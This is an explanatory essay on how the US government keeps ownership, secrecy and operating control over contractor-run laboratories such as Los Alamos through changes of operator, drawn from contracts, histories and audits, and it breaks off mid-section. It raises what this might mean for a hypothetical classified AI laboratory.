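# Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories: state control under changing operators, and what it suggests for a classified AI laboratory

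## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory?

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and an outside operator runs the site under contract. The operator, which can be a university, a company or a joint venture, employs the scientists and manages their work. The United States uses this arrangement to design its nuclear weapons and submarine reactors, and for most of the Department of Energy's civilian research. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the model dates from the Second World War, when the federal government asked the University of California to run what is now Los Alamos. Sixteen of the department's seventeen laboratories now use it.

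### Who does what at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in northern New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons and makes their plutonium cores, called pits. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear sites, has custody of the laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency within the department, oversees Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the department, directs the laboratories that design reactors for warships.

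Triad National Security, rather than any of these bodies, runs Los Alamos from day to day. Its members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization. NNSA's contract page, *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, lists the previous operator as Los Alamos National Security, another joint company, which ran the laboratory until 1 November 2018. Before that, the University of California had managed the laboratory alone for most of its history, according to *Triad Appears to Lock Up Los Alamos Contract, With No Protests Filed* (Leone, 2018).

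The government owns the site. Its contract with Triad, published as NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, also gives it ownership of nearly every record that Triad acquires or produces in the work. Triad owns some records, mainly personnel files, legal papers, records of its own board, and certain purchasing and licensing files, but the government can ask for these or for copies when the contract ends. Triad also took over its predecessor's subcontracts, permits, leases and lawsuits, and it has agreed to pass its own on to the next contractor.

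The scientists work for Triad. The contract states that they are not employees of NNSA or the government, though the government pays for nearly everything they do. Between June 2018 and the end of January 2026, NNSA committed $32.1 billion to the contract, about $4.2 billion of it in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025. Triad recovers its allowable costs from this money and earns a fee on top. For that fiscal year, the fee had a fixed part of $22.3 million and an award fee of up to $28.5 million, which depended on the government's yearly rating of Triad's work. Even if Triad had earned the full award fee, the two parts together would have been little more than one percent of the money NNSA committed that year.

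NNSA decides what the laboratory is for and judges how well the operator has done. In its evaluation plan for 2025, NNSA (2024) set Triad six goals and tied a share of the award fee to each: 35 percent for nuclear weapons work, 10 percent each for global nuclear security and for science, and 15 percent each for site operations, construction and leadership. NNSA and Triad try to agree on the plan, but if they cannot, NNSA issues its own. An NNSA official alone decides how much of the fee Triad has earned.

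Triad received a "Very Good" rating and 89 percent of the award fee for that year, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), published in December. The evaluators credited it with delivering its first stockpile-quality pit almost three months early. They also recorded construction projects over budget and behind schedule, and only five of ten planned weapon experiments at the laboratory's main X-ray test facility. A year earlier, Robbins (2024), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, had rated Triad "Excellent", with 91 percent of the fee. The lower rating cost Triad almost nothing because the available fee had grown, and it earned roughly $25 million in both years. In its first year, based on the figures in the contract's fee table, Triad earned only about two-thirds of the award fee and went without some $7.7 million.

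NNSA can also remove the operator. The mildest way is to let the contract expire. Triad's contract had a base term of five years, followed by five one-year options that only NNSA could exercise. NNSA has exercised all five, so the contract now ends on 31 October 2028. NNSA may terminate it earlier if Triad defaults and does not fix the problem within ten days of a notice, or if a federal contracting officer determines that termination is in the government's interest. Without ending the contract, the government can order Triad to take its most senior manager off the work for serious performance failures.

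### The contract and the range of operators

Triad's agreement is a management and operating contract, the long-term federal contract under which an operator runs a government-owned site. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the government sets the objectives and the operator supplies the people and private-sector management practices. Congress authorized this arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which let the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime sites, hire private organizations to run them.

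Los Alamos is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a legal category of contractor-run research body meant for long-term needs that government staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) identifies two features that set these centers apart. They get more access to government data, staff and facilities than a normal contractor does, and they have a long-term relationship with one sponsoring agency, which may renew their contracts for up to five years at a time. In return, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use their privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

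Not every management and operating contract covers an FFRDC. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a table dated 7 July 2026, has 37 entries. Of these, 24 are management and operating contracts, and most of the others are for cleaning up old sites. Sixteen of the 24 cover FFRDCs. The other eight cover one laboratory, the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which works for Naval Reactors, and sites such as weapons plants, an oil reserve and a waste repository. The selection below shows how much the operators differ.

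| Laboratory | Operator | Members or parent | Contract awarded | Type of fee | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M | 2018 | Fixed and award | Yes |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | 2007 | Award | Yes |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | 2016 | Fixed and award | Yes |
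| Naval Nuclear Laboratory | Fluor Marine Propulsion | Fluor | 2018 | Fixed | No |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | University of Chicago | 2006 | Incentive | Yes |
| SLAC | Stanford University | Stanford University | 1962 | Award | Yes |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle | Battelle | 2002 | Award | Yes |

Fluor's contract with Naval Reactors has no award fee, so Naval Reactors cannot use a yearly grade tied to payment to control the company. Argonne's operator earns an incentive fee, which is set by a formula agreed in advance. Stanford has held its contract since 1962, which shows that a GOCO laboratory can keep the same operator for decades.

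The end date for Livermore's contract in the table is uncertain. The Department of Energy lists it as 30 September 2026, whereas NNSA describes a formal extension to 30 September 2031. The later date looks right because NNSA had already announced the extension as complete.

### Two other ways to run a laboratory

The department manages one of its laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, directly, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Civil servants run that laboratory under federal rules on hiring and pay. Many of those rules do not apply at an FFRDC, because the staff work for a contractor. The Congressional Research Service gives this flexibility as a main reason for the model, since people have long believed that the government struggles to recruit and keep scientists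 under its own rules. Sandia also says that contractor staff are largely insulated from political pressure. That is the laboratory's description of itself, and the government's power to have a laboratory's top manager removed gives some reason to doubt it.

At the other end is the private defense contractor that designs missiles in its own plant. The federal government buys more research from industry than from FFRDCs. In fiscal year 2020 it committed $46.5 billion to research and development by industry, $42.4 billion to work by its own agencies and $15.4 billion to FFRDCs. A private contractor may do secret work under close federal inspection, but it owns the plant and employs the team. If the government falls out with the company, it can cancel the order, but then it has to find another plant. It cannot do what NNSA did at Los Alamos in 2018, which was to install a rival firm in the same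 building with the same equipment and files.

### Secrecy, and three kinds of control

A good part of what happens at Los Alamos is secret, and three terms are needed to follow how.

Classification is the government's formal decision that information needs protection because its release would harm national security. Information is classified as Secret if the expected harm is serious damage, and as Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage.

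A security clearance, which the Department of Energy calls an access authorization, is the government's permission for a particular person to see classified information. Triad must check a candidate's background and test for illegal drugs, but the department grants the clearance, and a new employee may not see classified material until it does.

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear secrets. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes this information secret unless the government declassifies it or removes it from the category.

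If a physicist employed by Triad discovers something new about how a warhead behaves, that discovery is a government secret, and neither the physicist nor Triad has the authority to release it. Plenty of other work at the laboratory is open. NNSA's contract allows the scientists to publish and argue in public as other scientists do, within the limits of classification and a few similar duties.

It is therefore useful to distinguish three kinds of state control. Ownership concerns who holds the site, the equipment and the records. Secrecy concerns who decides what is secret and who may see it. Operating direction concerns who sets the rules of daily work, from safety procedures to the approval of a new building. At Los Alamos, much of the operating direction comes through directives, which are Department of Energy orders that bind an operator once they are written into its contract.

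At Los Alamos the government holds all three, but one can exist without the others. A private firm doing secret work in its own plant is under federal secrecy without federal ownership. When the government declassifies a body of data, it gives up secrecy over that data but keeps the laboratory. Government ownership can also be incomplete. The GAO report mentions a $6.4 billion expansion of NNSA's Kansas City plant through lease-to-own agreements, under which the government acquires the buildings only over time. The plant still makes nuclear weapons parts under a management and operating contract.

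Operating direction is probably the easiest of the three to loosen, since that requires no sale or change in the law. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered a revision of the department's rules on large construction projects so that officials could delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million. The department's Office of Science has since delegated such decisions for 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratory directors, who are employees of the operators. GAO warned that this could reduce federal oversight and found it too early to tell whether the change had saved any time or money. The government's title to those laboratories and the rules on classified information have not changed.

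### The claim to test

These laboratories are usually said to stay under state control when their operators change. On its face, this seems plausible. Los Alamos is on its third operator, and Sandia's operator changed from Western Electric to Lockheed Martin and then, in 2017, to Honeywell. The government still owns both laboratories, and nuclear weapons data are still secret by statute, whoever runs the laboratories. If this pattern is general, replacing the company that runs a classified AI laboratory (a hypothetical site where a government would have advanced AI developed as secret work) would not by itself make the work public or end state control of it.

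But "control" in that account covers property, secrecy and daily direction together, and evidence of control over one is easily mistaken for evidence of control over the others. The government's unbroken ownership of the land is weak evidence of who decides how a plutonium building runs day to day. The government can also have a power without using it fully. NNSA has the contractual right to see every facility and record at Los Alamos, yet GAO has reported for more than 30 years that the Department of Energy oversees its operators inadequately. A fair test has to compare what the government could do, and what it did, before and after each change of operator, treating property, secrecy and daily direction separately.

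## Why did the government keep the laboratories and hire others to run them?

Los Alamos got its first operator because physicists did not want to work for the Army. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build an atomic bomb, and he wanted the military to control the design work. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley theorist he chose as director, had to find the staff. Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, two prominent physicists, resisted joining a military laboratory, and the University of California became the operator as a compromise, as Seidel (1992) recounts in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*. Groves could not easily insist on military control, because civilian scientists could choose their own jobs and most of the people he needed already had important war work.

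Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped direct wartime research, set out the terms in a letter to Oppenheimer on 25 February 1943. The laboratory would begin on "a strictly civilian basis", with the university handling staff and purchasing. Commissioned officers would make up the scientific and engineering staff once the work turned to large and dangerous experiments, which would not happen before January 1944. Bacher handed in a resignation that would take effect on the day the Army made this change, but the Army never made it.

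### The wartime contract

The university knew very little about the project. Robert Underhill, who negotiated the contract as secretary to the Regents, the university's governing board, heard that it would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year, but nobody told him or the Regents what it was for. Robert Sproul, the university's president, once speculated in public that it might be a "death ray", according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018). Only the professors who worked on the project understood it, and the university had to trust their judgment that the work was proper. They included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

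Seidel thinks the university's contract to run Los Alamos was an afterthought, because the Army had already picked the site, the main equipment and many of the scientists. The history *Los Alamos* dates the university's selection to 1 January 1943, after construction had begun. A first letter that month proposed to pay $150,000 for seven months of "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer. The final contract, of 15 April 1943, made the university responsible for business management and technical purchasing.

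The Army kept nearly everything else. It owned the site, which it had taken over from a boys' school under wartime powers. Groves had chosen Oppenheimer as director over Lawrence's objections. An Army commander was stationed at the laboratory, and for security reasons the university had no representative there with authority to match the commander's or Oppenheimer's. The Army therefore had sole ownership of the site and full control over secrecy. Direction of the work was more mixed, because Oppenheimer was a Berkeley professor, though he answered to Groves. Seidel, writing at Los Alamos in 1992, concluded that the university had only ever run the laboratory "nominally", supplying staff and purchasing services without directing the work. The university still held the contract then, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role.

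### What Congress decided in 1946

The contract was due to end within months of the war's end. Underhill had told Oppenheimer in March 1944 to plan a "tapering off". After the war, Colonel K. D. Nichols, the Army engineer who administered the project, told Underhill that a government agency would take over and set the contract to end in March 1946. The government's first peacetime plan was thus to run Los Alamos without the university. But Congress spent months debating who should control atomic energy, and the Army kept postponing the end date while it waited for a decision.

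The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States, no matter who had made it. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could make an atomic weapon without its authorization. The rule on plant ownership was still in the U.S. Code (2010), with exceptions for licensed plants and those of the United States Enrichment Corporation.

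Congress told the President to transfer to the Commission the atomic research facilities that the government already owned. Los Alamos became Commission property because the Army had built it. Congress did not separately require weapons design laboratories to belong to the state, and the ban on private weapons-making expressly exempted weapons research. In principle, a private laboratory could have studied weapon design, but it could not have owned the plutonium it worked with.

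Congress let the Commission choose who would run the sites. The Commission had to do some research in its own facilities and support research by outside institutions, and it could lend them its buildings and equipment. It could hire companies to run its production plants "to the extent deemed necessary". Those companies had to accept frequent inspections and federal safety and security rules, and they needed permission to subcontract. Congress also required every contractor, in a laboratory or a plant, to keep its staff away from secret nuclear data until the FBI had investigated and the Commission had approved them.

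Congress allowed the Commission to hire employees outside the civil service and federal pay laws wherever it thought this necessary. The Commission could therefore have hired the scientists at Los Alamos directly and set their salaries itself.

### The university tries to leave

When the Act became law in August 1946, the Regents announced that they wanted to hand over Los Alamos around October. Sproul agreed, saying he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", though he also wanted to keep Lawrence close to atomic research. The Army asked for a delay until the President had appointed the commissioners, and the Regents gave way.

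Underhill then notified the Commission that the contract would end on 30 June 1947. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, replied that the university was "uniquely qualified" and asked for another year, promising it as much local responsibility as the national program allowed. Underhill agreed but told the laboratory's new director, whom Groves had appointed without consulting the university, that this was definitely the last year. Sproul treated the extension as provisional, joking that the two sides were engaged but "the banns are not to be published" yet. Pelfrey says the 1947 extension was for five years, but the letters Seidel cites concern a single year.

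In the letters, the university's officers kept trying to set a date for leaving. Some later accounts make the university sound more willing. Dale and Moy (2000), in *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, write that it had "few scruples" about continuing weapons work at Los Alamos, which is hard to reconcile with the letters.

They changed their minds because of Lawrence's next machine, the Bevatron, a particle accelerator that would cost $9.6 million. In 1947 Lawrence wanted the Commission to pay for it. He expected to get the money easily, but Brookhaven, a new Commission laboratory in New York, also wanted an accelerator, and the Commission's scientific advisers put off the decision. Underhill wrote to Sproul that the Regents had always wanted to be rid of Los Alamos but might now cooperate if doing so helped to pay for the Bevatron. He also expected a summons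 to the White House, where officials would press the university to stay.

Underhill first proposed very tight conditions for any new contract, but Lawrence persuaded him to relax them if the Commission took on all but nominal responsibility for Los Alamos. In January 1948 Wilson told Sproul that the university would act only as the Commission's agent there and that Lawrence would have "a free run of the place". The university stayed on as contractor, and Lawrence got his accelerator.

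### Why the Commission wanted contractors

Dale and Moy point out that the Commission had the legal power to absorb the laboratories into the government but chose not to. A main reason, they write, was that most of the scientific staff did not want to join the civil service or the military and expected more freedom and better pay at a university or a company. Davis, who spent years as a senior official at the Commission and later the Department of Energy, doubts in *GOCO History in DOE* that the government could have recruited such people as federal employees even in wartime.

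Pay is the weaker part of this explanation, because the Commission could set salaries outside the federal scale. But scientists it hired directly would still have worked for the government, which had been Bacher and Rabi's main objection in 1943.

The Commission also wanted industrial skill. Sandia had begun as the branch of Los Alamos that turned weapon designs into products a factory could make. The university declined to keep running it in 1948, and the Commission persuaded the telephone company AT&T to take over. The commissioners wanted the technical ability of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, and the manufacturing experience of its subsidiary Western Electric. Earlier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the University of Chicago had thought that running nuclear production facilities in peacetime did not suit an educational institution, and Monsanto, a chemical company, replaced it. At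 both sites the operator asked to leave, and the government found another contractor instead of running the laboratory with its own staff.

### A second laboratory for the same university

In 1952 the university agreed to set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, about 35 miles east of Berkeley, as a branch of Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory. The United States was fighting in Korea, and supporters of the plan argued that two laboratories competing for people and programs would keep the country ahead of the Soviet Union.

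Livermore is the best evidence that the arrangement had become a deliberate policy. The university had signed the Los Alamos contract without knowing what the laboratory was for, and then found it difficult to get out. Livermore had no old contract to extend, and after nine years at Los Alamos the university knew what a weapons laboratory did.

Pelfrey calls the relationship that followed "mutuality". For about three decades after the war, the government set the laboratories' programs and budgets but gave them wide freedom in how to meet their goals. It could not fire their staff, who were university employees, and the two sides settled disputes by discussion. The university took a modest fixed payment for its costs, to show that it was performing a public service. In Pelfrey's view, the university held most of the power.

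This seems to contradict Seidel, who thinks the university barely ran the laboratories at all. Both accounts can be true if the laboratory directors held the power. Congress listened to them, and they worked far from the university president's office. In that case, the state directed operations fairly loosely in these decades, even though it owned the sites and controlled the secrets.

### Early objections and the Bell Report

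Business groups were among the first to object. In 1960 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers complained that the Commission's laboratories were competing with private firms. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress, dismissed the complaint. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, was a senator from New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia. Federal employees also objected, because contractors were doing work that civil servants might have done. The House Appropriations Committee found that contracts with nonprofit organizations were often "merely a subterfuge" to avoid civil service pay limits.

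In 1961, President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of contractors for research. Federal spending on research had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion, and outside institutions did more than 80 percent of the work. The Bureau of the Budget published Bell's review in 1962 as the *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*, usually known as the Bell Report.

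Bell and his colleagues supported contracting but insisted that full-time officials, answerable to the President and Congress, must decide what work to do, who does it, when and at what cost. They worried that officials could lose that power without formally giving it away. An official who cannot judge a contractor's technical advice has to accept it, so the contractor in effect makes the decision. Many contracts, each sensible by itself, could also leave the government without the expertise it needed to supervise them. The reviewers, thinking mainly of the Department of Defense, wrote that the government had in some cases come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees do the job of senior officials.

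The reviewers were more comfortable with government-owned sites run by contractors. They wrote that the government had been able to keep "most of the controls inherent in direct Federal operations" at these sites while gaining flexibility in staffing and management. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission took part in the review, so the Commission was partly judging its own arrangement. The reviewers' warning about expertise also applies to these sites, because owning the building does not help an official judge whether a warhead design is sound.

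The report's main remedy was to strengthen the government's own capabilities, with higher federal salaries and more challenging work for government laboratories. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress that he had approved the report, but it did little to reduce the reliance on contractors. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) reported that federal research money had risen to $17.3 billion and that about 80 percent of it still went through outside organizations.

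### Protest and renewal

The objections at the University of California were moral as well as administrative. Many professors and students thought a university committed to open inquiry should not run secret laboratories for weapons of mass destruction.

In 1970, during the Vietnam War, a committee of the Academic Senate, the faculty's representative body, examined the university's link with the weapons laboratories. Paul Zinner, a political scientist, led the committee. All but one of its members accepted the link as "in principle not inappropriate". The committee was more troubled by the university's neglect of the laboratories than by the weapons work itself, calling the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" and the Regents' part "largely ornamental". It wanted closer supervision, a smaller share of weapons research, and a Livermore independent of Berkeley. The Regents made Livermore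 independent and appointed two advisory committees, and the university continued to run the laboratories.

Demonstrations continued under the next two presidents, David Saxon and David Gardner, and some groups campaigned to close the laboratories or convert them to other work. Both presidents answered that elected leaders should decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons. As long as the country needed them, they argued, the university was performing a public service, and its management protected the scientists' freedom to give the government unbiased advice. That argument made renewal almost automatic, because a Regent who accepted it had no reason to refuse a contract unless national policy changed.

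Of the faculty reports that Pelfrey reviews, only one, from a committee under Malcolm Jendresen in 1989, called for the university to withdraw entirely from weapons work. The others asked for better oversight, which the university could promise while still renewing its contracts. Faculty opposed the university's role in running the laboratories in a 1990 poll, but in 1996 they backed it by 61 percent to 39.

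The protests may have had less effect than they would have had elsewhere. The number of Pentagon research centers, many of them under similar contracts, fell from 39 in the early 1960s to eight by 1976, after Congress capped their funding and campuses turned against military research. Some closed at the request of the universities that ran them. So a contract of this kind could end when the university or Congress wanted it to. Dale and Moy found that the Commission's laboratories had no major losses in the same years. These laboratories had taken on other research when weapons budgets fell, and in the 1970s they gained a large new energy program.

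The renewals at Los Alamos and Livermore therefore involved some choice, though less as time went on. In 1948 the government and the university each had something the other wanted, and they struck a bargain that they chose to repeat in 1952. After that the university held the contracts for half a century without facing a competitor. When the Department of Energy considered inviting other bids for the 1992 contracts, Gardner said the university would not compete, so the department dropped the idea and negotiated a renewal with a larger fee that depended on performance. An advisory committee to the university's president had concluded in 1990 that the role was "an outgrowth of history" and that the university would probably not take it on if it were starting afresh. The 1943 contract number, W-7405-ENG-36, also stayed in use. It appears on the title page of Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan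 District History* (1961) and on Seidel's 1992 paper.

These negotiations never covered state ownership or secrecy, which Congress had dealt with in 1946. The Regents could decide only whether their university would stay. If they had voted to leave, the government would still have owned the laboratories, and after Oak Ridge and Sandia it had good reason to expect it could find another operator.

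## What stops a new operator from relaxing secrecy or federal control?

When Triad took over Los Alamos on 1 November 2018, it could choose the laboratory's top managers, but it inherited the secrets and security orders and had to offer jobs to nearly all the existing staff. It could not make the laboratory more open by changing its policy, because an act of Congress makes nuclear weapons data secret. It had more say over daily work, but its contract still bound it to more than a hundred directives and other requirements, and only a federal official could remove one.

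Secrecy would be difficult for anyone to relax, including the officials who oversee the laboratory. The operator would also find it difficult to relax the directives, but the government could do so fairly easily.

### The law on nuclear secrets

Information counts as Restricted Data because of its subject. NNSA's June 2018 contract with Triad uses the Atomic Energy Act's definition, which covers "all data" on the design of nuclear weapons, so a new result in that area is secret before any official has reviewed it.

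For most other government secrets, an official decides under a presidential order that the information needs protection, and documents containing it are marked. A President can rewrite that order, but only Congress can change the definition of Restricted Data.

Section 142 of the Act governs how data leave the category. The Department of Energy can declassify the data, or it can agree with the Department of Defense to move them into a category called Formerly Restricted Data if they mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons and the ordinary secrecy rules can protect them well enough. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, and the limits on sending it to other countries do not change. An operator can argue for either decision but has no power to make it.

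The department also grants the clearances. Triad first has to check the person's background by verifying their education, contacting employers from the past three years, running a credit check and, where the law allows, checking with local law enforcement. If the local security office agrees, Triad may let a new employee start the job before the clearance arrives, but without access to classified material.

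If the department later suspends an employee's clearance, Triad has to move the employee to any available work that does not require one, at the same base pay. If there is no such work, Triad may put the employee on paid leave with NNSA's agreement. The employee can ask for a hearing. If the administrative judge decides to revoke the clearance, an employee on paid leave goes on unpaid leave until the case is finally settled. So the government can keep a particular scientist away from weapons work without asking Triad to dismiss anyone.

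Triad itself and its agents, employees and subcontractors may face prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act or two sections of federal espionage law if they break these rules. The offenses include failing to protect classified information as well as disclosing it, so a manager who dismantled the safeguards could be prosecuted even if no document left the site.

The government covers the operator against most claims from the public after a nuclear accident, but the operator can still face civil penalties for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules. An individual employee can be prosecuted for a knowing and willful violation that causes a nuclear incident, or would have caused one if undetected.

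### What the contract adds

Only a contracting officer, a federal official authorized to sign and amend contracts, can waive a contract requirement, accept work that falls short of it or change a term. If another NNSA official tells Triad that it may ignore a rule, that assurance does not bind the government. A new operator therefore cannot loosen the rules through an informal agreement with NNSA's local staff.

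The contracting officer also controls the list of directives. In 2018 the list included orders on information security, personnel security, insider threats, counterintelligence and the control of nuclear weapon data. The officer can add, change or delete requirements without Triad's consent, but must first notify Triad in writing. Triad then has 30 days to explain how the change would affect cost, schedule and technical work. The officer decides, and must announce the decision at least 30 days before it takes effect.

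Triad may propose a substitute for a directive, based on good commercial practice. It must explain the benefits and show that the substitute would not compromise safety or security, and it cannot use the substitute until NNSA formally approves it. If the substitute turns out badly, the contracting officer can reinstate the directive. Triad cannot use this procedure to avoid complying with a law or federal regulation.

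The contract can change in much the same way. The contracting officer can unilaterally revise many clauses when the law, regulations or certain policies change. NNSA has issued modifications numbered up to 186, so some of the 2018 terms may have changed.

#### Property and records

The government owns almost everything that Triad buys for the laboratory. If Triad orders a microscope and charges it to the contract as a direct cost, ownership passes straight from the seller to the government, and Triad may use the microscope only for work under the contract. Triad cannot build up its own stock of equipment and take it when it leaves.

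The government also carries most of an owner's risk. If the microscope burns in a laboratory fire, Triad does not have to pay for it unless its managers acted in bad faith, failed to take reasonable steps to follow written instructions on protecting it, or failed to maintain a proper system for looking after property.

Triad owns the few types of record described earlier, but the government may inspect and copy those too. When the contract ends, Triad must hand over all classified material unless the contracting officer lets it keep particular items, which stay under the same security rules. It may not keep any plutonium or enriched uranium.

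#### People

In 2018, Triad's contract named 13 key people, from the laboratory director to the head of facilities. For the first three years, Triad could not replace any of them by its own choice without written approval. If it did, it would forfeit three years of the government's reimbursement for that position, including salary, bonuses and relocation. At the time, the government reimbursed at most $487,000 a year for each key person, so an unapproved replacement could cost Triad about $1.5 million in pay alone. Each replacement starts a new three-year period.

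These terms make it costly for an operator to win the contract with a respected team and then send it elsewhere. They also give NNSA a say in who runs the laboratory.

The contracting officer can also order Triad to take an employee off the work if the department considers that person incompetent, careless, insubordinate or harmful to its mission, and Triad has failed to act. The order needs the approval of the NNSA Administrator or the Secretary of Energy.

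#### Money

The contracting officer can cut both Triad's fixed fee and its award fee if it fails to protect classified information. The size of the cut depends on how much harm the failure caused or could reasonably cause. The amounts below are based on Triad's first year, when it could earn at most $44.6 million for its main work.

| Degree of failure | Typical case | Share of earned fee lost | Loss from a full first-year fee |
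|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top Secret nuclear data lost, or put at risk | 26 to 100 percent | $11.6 million to $44.6 million |
| Second | Secret nuclear data lost, or put at risk | 11 to 25 percent | $4.9 million to $11.1 million |
| Third | Less serious failures | Up to 10 percent | Up to $4.5 million |

The officer may go below these ranges for mitigating factors, such as an event that Triad could not control or that it found and dealt with itself. Failing to report a loss promptly counts as a separate failure, so Triad has a financial reason to report losses promptly.

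NNSA does withhold large sums from operators. According to NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, the agency rated Livermore's operator "Unsatisfactory" for the 2008 fiscal year and paid it 49.5 percent of the available fee, about $16.1 million less than the maximum. The rating and fee covered the whole year's work, so they are not direct evidence of how NNSA punishes security failures. At Los Alamos, NNSA reduced the previous operator's fixed fee for 2014.

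Battelle and the two university systems behind Triad each guaranteed its performance, and the government can demand payment from any of them without suing Triad first. Triad was a new company in 2018, so without these guarantees it would have had little to lose beyond its fee.

#### Ending the work

Besides its broad powers to end the contract, described earlier, NNSA has milder options. The contracting officer can order Triad to stop all or part of the work for 90 days. NNSA can also give part of the work to another contractor or to federal employees, and Triad must let them onto the site and cooperate with them. If NNSA ends the contract completely, Triad must turn over completed and unfinished plans and drawings, and NNSA can require Triad to assign its subcontracts to the government.

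So Triad would have little leverage in a dispute over secrecy. It could not withhold the equipment, plans or government records, and the government could continue the work with someone else.

### Changing operators without emptying the laboratory

NNSA requires that the company operating Los Alamos have no purpose other than managing the laboratory. The operator, Triad, cannot replace any of its three members without written approval. If it uses a parent organization's computer systems, it must make sure that a successor can easily take over the data. These rules make it easier to remove Triad without disturbing the rest of the laboratory.

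NNSA planned four months for the 2018 change of operator and paid Triad a fixed $12.4 million for it. Triad had to submit a transition plan within 10 days of the start of this period. Within 30 days of the contract taking effect, it had to say how many people it expected to hire and which essential skills it needed to keep. It had to submit its benefit plans within 45 days and make its job offers within 90. Triad could take charge only after NNSA confirmed in writing that the transition was complete.

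Triad had to offer jobs first to qualified employees of the previous operator, except for the jobs of key people and the managers who reported directly to them. Anyone who stayed in the same job kept the same base salary. Triad also had to recognize their years of service and unused leave, take over the existing retirement plans and keep eligible employees in their pension plan or a comparable one.

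A new operator also does not have to repeat the background review for an employee who already has a valid clearance from the department or another federal agency. A weapons designer could therefore move from the old operator to the new one overnight, keeping the same job and access to the same secrets.

The old operator's procedures also stayed in force until Triad replaced them under the terms of the new contract, and Triad needed approval before changing any that required NNSA's consent. NNSA's approval of the old personnel policies, however, did not carry over, so Triad had to obtain it again.

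This continuity protects secrecy, because the people who know the rules stay and nobody has to rebuild the security system during the handover. It can also make it harder for a government to change a laboratory by changing its operator. NNSA told Triad to improve the laboratory's culture, particularly on safety, but also required it to offer jobs to most of the existing staff.

### A new operator tries to relax the rules

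Suppose that on a new operator's first day, its director plans to publish a physicist's new result on how the plutonium core of a warhead behaves. The director also plans to stop following the department's order on information security, which the director considers slow and outdated.

#### Publishing the result

The contract gives scientists a right to publish, but that right does not extend to classified information. A result about the core of a warhead is Restricted Data, so the contract gives a physicist who wants to publish it no right to do so, even with the director's approval.

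The contracting officer cannot lift the secrecy either, because it comes from the Atomic Energy Act and the officer can waive only requirements of the contract. The operator would have to persuade the Department of Energy to declassify the result. The department might instead agree with the Department of Defense to treat it as Formerly Restricted Data, which would still keep it out of a journal. If the department did declassify it, the physicist would still have to check other limits before publishing the paper, such as export controls and the rules on sensitive but unclassified nuclear information.

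If the director publishes without permission, the contract cannot undo the damage, because other governments can copy the paper within minutes. But the contract and the law can make publishing ruinous for the people responsible. The director, the physicist and the company may face prosecution, and the department can suspend the director's and physicist's clearances and have them removed from the work.

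The contracting officer would normally also cut the operator's fee. If the result was Top Secret and the operator had otherwise earned the full $44.6 million, the cut would normally be at least $11.6 million and could be the entire fee. NNSA could also terminate the contract.

These penalties work mainly by deterrence, and they should work well on a director with a career and a company to protect. They would do less to stop someone determined to release the information whatever the punishment, but that person could work for any operator, or directly for the government.

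#### Dropping the security order

The order on information security binds the operator because it is on the contract's list of directives. A new operator has no grace period to decide whether to accept it. The old security procedures also stay in force when the new operator takes over.

The director could write to the contracting officer and propose a substitute for the order. The proposal would have to explain how the substitute would work, what it would save and why it would not weaken security. The operator would have to follow the existing order while NNSA assessed the proposal. The contracting officer could instead delete the order from the list, but would have to announce the change at least 30 days in advance, so the order would apply for at least the operator's first month.

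If the director stops following the order, the operator is in breach of its contract at once. The contracting officer can cut the operator's fee for putting classified information at risk, even if nothing leaks. For Top Secret nuclear data, creating that risk would be a failure of the first degree. The officer could also stop the work or send a notice of default, which would give the operator ten days to restore the order and avoid termination for default. Even if it did so, it could still lose part of its fee, and NNSA could end the contract in the government's interest.

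#### Who could say yes

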